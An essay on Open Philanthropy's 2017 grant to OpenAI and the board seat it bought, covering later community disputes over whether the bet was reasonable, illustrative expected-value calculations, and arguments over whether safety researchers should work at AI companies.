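In September, however, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, gave Christiano a voting seat on its board and a place on the safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, had advised Open Philanthropy when it made the 2017 grant, and was one of the safety researchers the old board considered in 2023.

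The restructuring terms may have helped Christiano get the seat. They required the nonprofit to add a director who was not also a director of the company, and he qualifies. If so, outside pressure opened a place for a safety researcher. But OpenAI chose him, at a time when it badly needed to look serious about safety, and it benefits from his reputation whether or not he changes anything. Ben Hoffman made much the same argument about Open Philanthropy's endorsement in 2017.

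Christiano's vote should count for more than Karnofsky's did, at least on safety. If the four committee members of 2025 still serve and the committee decides by simple majority, his vote decides the outcome when those four split evenly. That happens in 6 of the 16 ways they could vote, or 37.5%, compared with 27% for Karnofsky in 2021. Altman is not a member, and the committee has the final say on releases.

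Paul Christiano does not sound overconfident about his influence over OpenAI. He warned that people could soon lose control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it rises to the challenge, according to Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). Kolter, who chairs the committee, had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents when Christiano joined.

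## Was the grant a reasonable bet? The later dispute

Given what Open Philanthropy knew in 2017, the grant to OpenAI was a defensible bet, because even a small chance of influencing such an important lab could be worth far more than $30 million. People in the AI safety community still argue about the grant, but less about the money than about how likely the foundation was to influence OpenAI and how much harm it did by lending OpenAI its credibility.

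### Was failure predictable?

In 2024 Stephen Fowler, who writes about AI safety, argued that OpenAI was putting progress ahead of safety and that this had always been the default outcome, because companies and people seldom turn down huge profits or power. He thought funders should therefore distrust altruistic promises that will be lucrative to break and hard to enforce. He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should make decisions about AI safety again, and he named Karnofsky and Paul Christiano.

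One reader objected that OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017. Another replied that nonprofits can also amass wealth and power, and that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the nonprofit model once it got in their way. The reply is fair, but Fowler's conclusion still doesn't follow from his premises. As another participant pointed out, a company can be hard to influence and still worth trying to influence. That participant thought the effort had probably done more harm than good but had looked like a great idea beforehand.

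Buck Shlegeris replied to Fowler that the foundation had wanted to influence OpenAI's governance, not to speed it up. Fowler agreed, but thought the influence had been disappointing because the board could not get rid of Altman. Shlegeris answered that after the firing, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had implied a real chance that Altman would stay out. If he had, Fowler would hardly have called the influence disappointing.

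This example is weaker than it looks, because Altman could also have stayed away by taking most of the staff to Microsoft. But Shlegeris was right that anyone who calls the failure obvious needs evidence from the time of the decision. Fowler replied that the foundation knew OpenAI better than the average bettor. That may be true, but it does not show that the foundation could have foreseen the failure in 2017. Even Ben Hoffman, the foundation's best-known critic that year, thought the board seat would give it some real influence.

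Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has a better claim to have predicted the failure. He wrote that trying to influence AI companies from the inside had "failed in predictable ways" and had badly damaged trust in the community's leaders. He said he had argued against the strategy publicly since 2018, because he expected the companies' incentives to make it fail and conflicts of interest to do wider harm. Those warnings came after the 2017 grant, so they count more against the community's later decisions, such as encouraging people to take jobs at OpenAI, than against the grant itself.

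Trust suffered because people who want influence inside a company have to stay on good terms with it, so they can't say everything they think. Their supporters then have to guess what they are achieving. One participant in the dispute thought many effective altruists had trusted their leaders to have "secret good reasons" for helping such companies. Another admitted that, as a newcomer, he would have assumed that more experienced people knew better. A community could therefore overrate its influence even if its leaders never exaggerated it.

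Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, made a related criticism around the time of the firing. He thought effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with Altman by giving him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him, rarely criticising him, and then firing him without warning. Dai did not know whether they should have played politics better or less, or whether they had done about as well as anyone could expect from a weak position.

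Dai wrongly treats the grantmakers and the 2023 directors as a single actor, but he is right that the case for the 2017 grant depended heavily on trust.

### Did OpenAI need the money?

Some critics suspect that OpenAI might never have got going without the grant. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, put the probability of this at "effectively 0%". He was right that the grant did not create OpenAI, which was already more than a year old. He also wrote the EA Forum comment that described Karnofsky as "holding space" for safety concerns on the board, so that favourable account comes from the donor.

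Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner, or its other donors might have given more. He doubted that the grant had sped up AI at all and hoped it had slowed AI down.

One reader asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could raise money on better terms elsewhere. Moskovitz replied that young organisations normally give their main backers seats. As he remembered it, Altman's attitude was "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." If Altman was that relaxed about the money, the grant probably didn't speed OpenAI up much, but it can't have given the foundation much leverage either.

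The best reply to Moskovitz was that research depends partly on luck, and money buys more attempts. His critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts big investors. OpenAI's nonprofit eventually received roughly $135 million, including the grant, which would give it a 1 − 0.99¹³⁵, or about 74%, chance of at least one breakthrough. Without the grant, it would have had $105 million and a chance of about 65%. So the grant would have raised OpenAI's chance of success by nine percentage points, provided nobody else had replaced the money.

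A former board member of Vicarious, another AI start-up, thought this was a bad analogy. In his experience, investors in a research laboratory got excited about its story and about smaller results well before any breakthrough. He also pointed out that OpenAI should have been able to draw on its first backers' promise of up to $1 billion.

He is probably right about investors, but wrong to count on the promised $1 billion, most of which never arrived. Musk left the board less than a year after the grant. According to a figure Fowler quoted, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. This implies total spending of about $32 million, so a $10 million instalment of the grant could have paid for nearly a third of the year's work.

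The grant mattered to OpenAI for two or three years, until Microsoft invested $1 billion. The grant may have sped up some research or postponed the search for investors with much more to spend. Nobody can say with much confidence which effect was larger.

### Staff and reputation

Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at the safety organisation Redwood Research, asked why critics focused on the $30 million. People from the community had spent years working directly on making OpenAI's systems more capable, and he thought this work was surely worth far more than the grant. He did see a connection between the two, because the grant came with a vague general endorsement of the inside game.

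Fowler also thought that the foundation's relationship with OpenAI had led people to work there and had made OpenAI look safer than it was. If so, the grant could have had a much larger effect through recruitment than through anything OpenAI bought with it. In a 2023 discussion, one participant guessed that staff with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though most of them were not there because of the grant. If the grant was responsible for 5% of their effect, an invented figure, it would have brought powerful AI forward by between nine days and almost eight weeks.

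But the same people could also make OpenAI safer. In that 2023 discussion, a commenter named Ryan, probably Ryan Greenblatt, thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He argued that it had cost little and made OpenAI easier to influence, and that this influence had led to more emphasis on alignment. He also thought community members at OpenAI had probably done more good than harm.

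Another exchange in the discussion relied on guesses, because nobody had measured the grant's effect on the speed of the AI race or on OpenAI's focus on alignment. A defender thought the grant would be an amazingly good trade if it made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but added that the true speed-up was probably much larger. A critic thought a speed-up of 0.1% might already do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was so unsure that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

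People also changed their verdicts on the grant with the news. In July 2023, after OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, one commenter thought the grant had been worthwhile. Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had at the time, while the amount used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. Within a year of the promise, OpenAI had closed the team that was to receive the computing power.

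The day after the firing in November 2023, a commenter still thought the grant looked like a good bet. Another worried that Altman and Brockman would return and remove the safety-focused directors, which is close to what happened. These events show how easily people judge a bet by its latest result, but they could not change whether the 2017 decision was reasonable when the foundation made it.

### An example with invented numbers

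A simple calculation can separate these disagreements. The grant was worth making if the chance of decisive influence, multiplied by the value of that influence, was greater than the money spent plus the harm from endorsing OpenAI and speeding it up.

The numbers below are invented, with decisive influence over OpenAI valued at $10 billion. Someone who worries little about harm puts the cost of the endorsement at $20 million and of added speed at $10 million, while someone who worries a lot puts them at $100 million and $150 million.

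| View of the grant | Chance of decisive influence | Expected gain | Harm | Money | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about influence, little worry about harm | 2% | $200 million | $30 million | $30 million | +$140 million |
| Doubtful about influence, little worry about harm | 0.2% | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million | −$40 million |
| Hopeful about influence, great worry about harm | 2% | $200 million | $250 million | $30 million | −$80 million |
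| Doubtful about influence, great worry about harm | 0.2% | $20 million | $250 million | $30 million | −$260 million |

With these numbers, the $30 million is the least important factor. If the grant had been free, every result would be $30 million better, but none would change from a loss to a gain. Fowler suggested other uses for the money, such as running MIRI for about a decade or buying Super Bowl advertisements about AI safety for three to five years. These are reasonable alternatives, but whether the grant could change what OpenAI did matters much more.

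Fowler, Habryka and Shlegeris disagree mainly about the chance of influence. Fowler calls broken promises the default and Habryka calls the failure predictable, which both imply that the chance was tiny. Shlegeris thinks they haven't shown that. In the example, someone who worries little about harm should support the grant if the chance is above 0.6%, and someone who worries a lot should want at least 2.8%, but few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart.

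The seat's failure to give the community lasting influence is weak evidence about whether the grant was a reasonable bet. Failure was 98% likely if the chance of success was 2%, and 99.8% likely if it was 0.2%. Someone who initially found those two estimates equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of only about 50.5%. How the failure happened is more informative. The directors lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them, and neither was true in the same way in 2017.

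The other large disagreement is about the harm from the endorsement, and here the critics have a better case. The foundation could expect its support to help OpenAI's reputation even if Karnofsky never changed a decision. But the endorsement did harm only if OpenAI was worse than whichever laboratory would otherwise have hired the same people, and that was far from clear in 2017.

### Was the mistake losing the seat?

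One commenter thought the grant still didn't look as bad as others claimed. They argued that a board seat at what became the leading AI company, with a nonprofit in control, was a lot to get for $30 million. Losing the seat destroyed its value, and the commenter was surprised that the community had not fought harder to keep one of its most important assets.

This argument has some merit, because a safety advocate on the board might matter most when AI becomes very powerful. A seat that lasts until then could be worth much more than one that ends in 2023. By voting to fire Altman, Toner and McCauley risked both of the community's seats. If they had stayed quiet, they might have been on the board for later decisions about much more dangerous systems.

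But Altman was already trying to remove Toner, so staying quiet might not have saved her seat. Directors who never oppose the chief executive for fear of losing their seats also have little influence to protect. And the foundation had no known right to choose Karnofsky's successor, so it's unclear what leverage it could have used.

The commenter also wrote that safety advocates seemed to make up half the board at the start of 2023, but only two of its eight or nine directors had ties to the community. If others made the same mistake, they also overestimated the community's power.

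### Should funders pay for bets that fail?

Some critics wanted those who had backed cooperation with AI companies to step down as leaders. Others replied that if leaders lose their positions whenever a bet fails, they will stop making risky bets, including good ones. One participant added that people seldom notice the good opportunities a funder misses, so a funder can look wise by making a few safe grants and ignoring everything else.

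That is a good argument against judging grantmakers only by results, but not against judging them at all. Another commenter proposed asking how leaders treated people who disagreed with them. Someone who made a difficult decision and took objections seriously deserves more patience than someone who used their influence to silence critics. Karnofsky does fairly well by that standard, since he consulted some likely critics and answered objections in public.

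One reader recommended the "blameless" review that Google's engineers use after failures, which looks for causes without punishing anyone so that people will speak openly. A critic answered that this works when managers investigate their own staff, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. This was a good question because the foundation funds much of the field, so many of the people best placed to review its decisions have a reason not to offend it. The foundation could have commissioned a review itself, but it seems never to have published one.

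### Karnofsky's own verdict

Before the firing, Karnofsky defended the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked about grants that might do harm, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. He guessed that it cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place would have.

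He also distinguished OpenAI's record from the grant's. Much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, not just to give it money, and he thought this had brought benefits, though he did not give an example.

His overall verdict is unclear from the published transcript. He denies that the grant was "one of the better grants" but immediately adds that it wasn't among the worse ones, as if he had just praised it. The denial may be a transcription error, in which case he thought it was one of the better grants, or he may have meant that it was in neither group. The rest of his answer fits a favourable view, since he had just rejected the suggestion that the grant did more harm than good.

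No one can check his comparison with the company that might have existed instead, and a former director would like it to be true. But critics who blame OpenAI for the AI race are also guessing what would have happened without OpenAI.

### What participants can't say

Board discussions are confidential, so the directors may be unable to say whether the seat led OpenAI to drop a dangerous plan or whether OpenAI ignored them.

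Readers of Fowler's post wondered whether OpenAI's exit agreements still prevented Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both left the company, from criticising it. Such a restriction could distort what the public hears about the grant now, but it can't explain why the foundation made the grant, because both men still worked at OpenAI in 2017.

Habryka thought a good public debate would be hard to arrange because most people who disagreed with him were bound by confidentiality or had strong reasons not to criticize AI companies. At least one participant offered to debate him, and thought that trying to gain influence from the inside still looked like a good decision. People who remain close to a company probably know the most about their influence over it, but they also have the most to lose by describing it candidly.

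### Should safety-minded people work at AI companies now?

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, he argued that a company with leading AI models can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't, by developing safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, making safety an advantage in recruiting, and telling the world what its most powerful models do.

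He thought many AI companies simply wanted to race, and rejected the common view that they would all like to slow down but can't because of their rivals. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly and the overall effect would be bad. Ten years earlier, the slowdown would have been larger but still moderate, and less useful because few people would have known what to do with the extra time.

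This is also a defence of the 2017 grant, though he didn't present it as one. If a delay was worth little at the time, speeding OpenAI up did little harm. But extra years might have been more useful than he allows, since researchers could have built the field and governments could have prepared.

Karnofsky acknowledged his bias. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so his family has a large financial stake in the company. He told listeners not to trust people at AI companies, himself included, but to judge their arguments.

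He had also become less hopeful about unusual governance structures. Around 2020 he was "kind of desperate" for something solid to work on, and governance seemed hard to undo. By 2025 he thought such structures were a risky experiment that could go wrong in unexpected ways, though he did not call them useless. This is the closest he has come in public to revising the hopes behind OpenAI's nonprofit board.

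Karnofsky was even less sure that anyone's work on AI would turn out well. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a typical project might have a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm, Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than that, though still just above even. He was talking about effects on the very distant future, where certainty is hardly possible.

In the invented example, if decisive influence had a 51% chance of doing $10 billion of good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, it would be worth only $200 million on average. A 2% chance of that influence would be worth $4 million, much less than the grant cost. A funder therefore needs to be fairly confident both that it would have influence and that the influence would do good.

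In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* urged safety-minded staff to quit. Bengio conceded that staff had real reasons to stay, since they have much more information and resources than the public. But he thought that their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of getting the next model ready to sell. He admitted that he had once played down the risks himself because he wanted to continue the work he loved.

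Bengio has an interest in the outcome too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI, and he told his readers that it needed people like them. But this also strengthens his argument, because it gives people who leave the companies something useful to do. Karnofsky was right that a company can replace most of them, but if they join LawZero or help hold the companies to account, their departure can be useful even if it hardly slows the companies down.

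Some had already made that choice. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thought competition pushed every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. His argument about incentives is the same as Fowler's, but he had worked at Anthropic, which safety advocates founded after leaving OpenAI.

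Staff can sometimes speak out without leaving. When another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the race, important staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the warning, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Insiders who can criticise their employer openly avoid one of the main drawbacks of trying to influence a company from within, for as long as the company tolerates it.

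The case for leaving in 2026 is stronger than the case against the grant was in 2017. The companies are now much richer, their systems are more dangerous, and there is a decade of evidence about how commercial pressure affects AI companies. In 2017 OpenAI was a small nonprofit willing to give a safety advocate a seat on its board.
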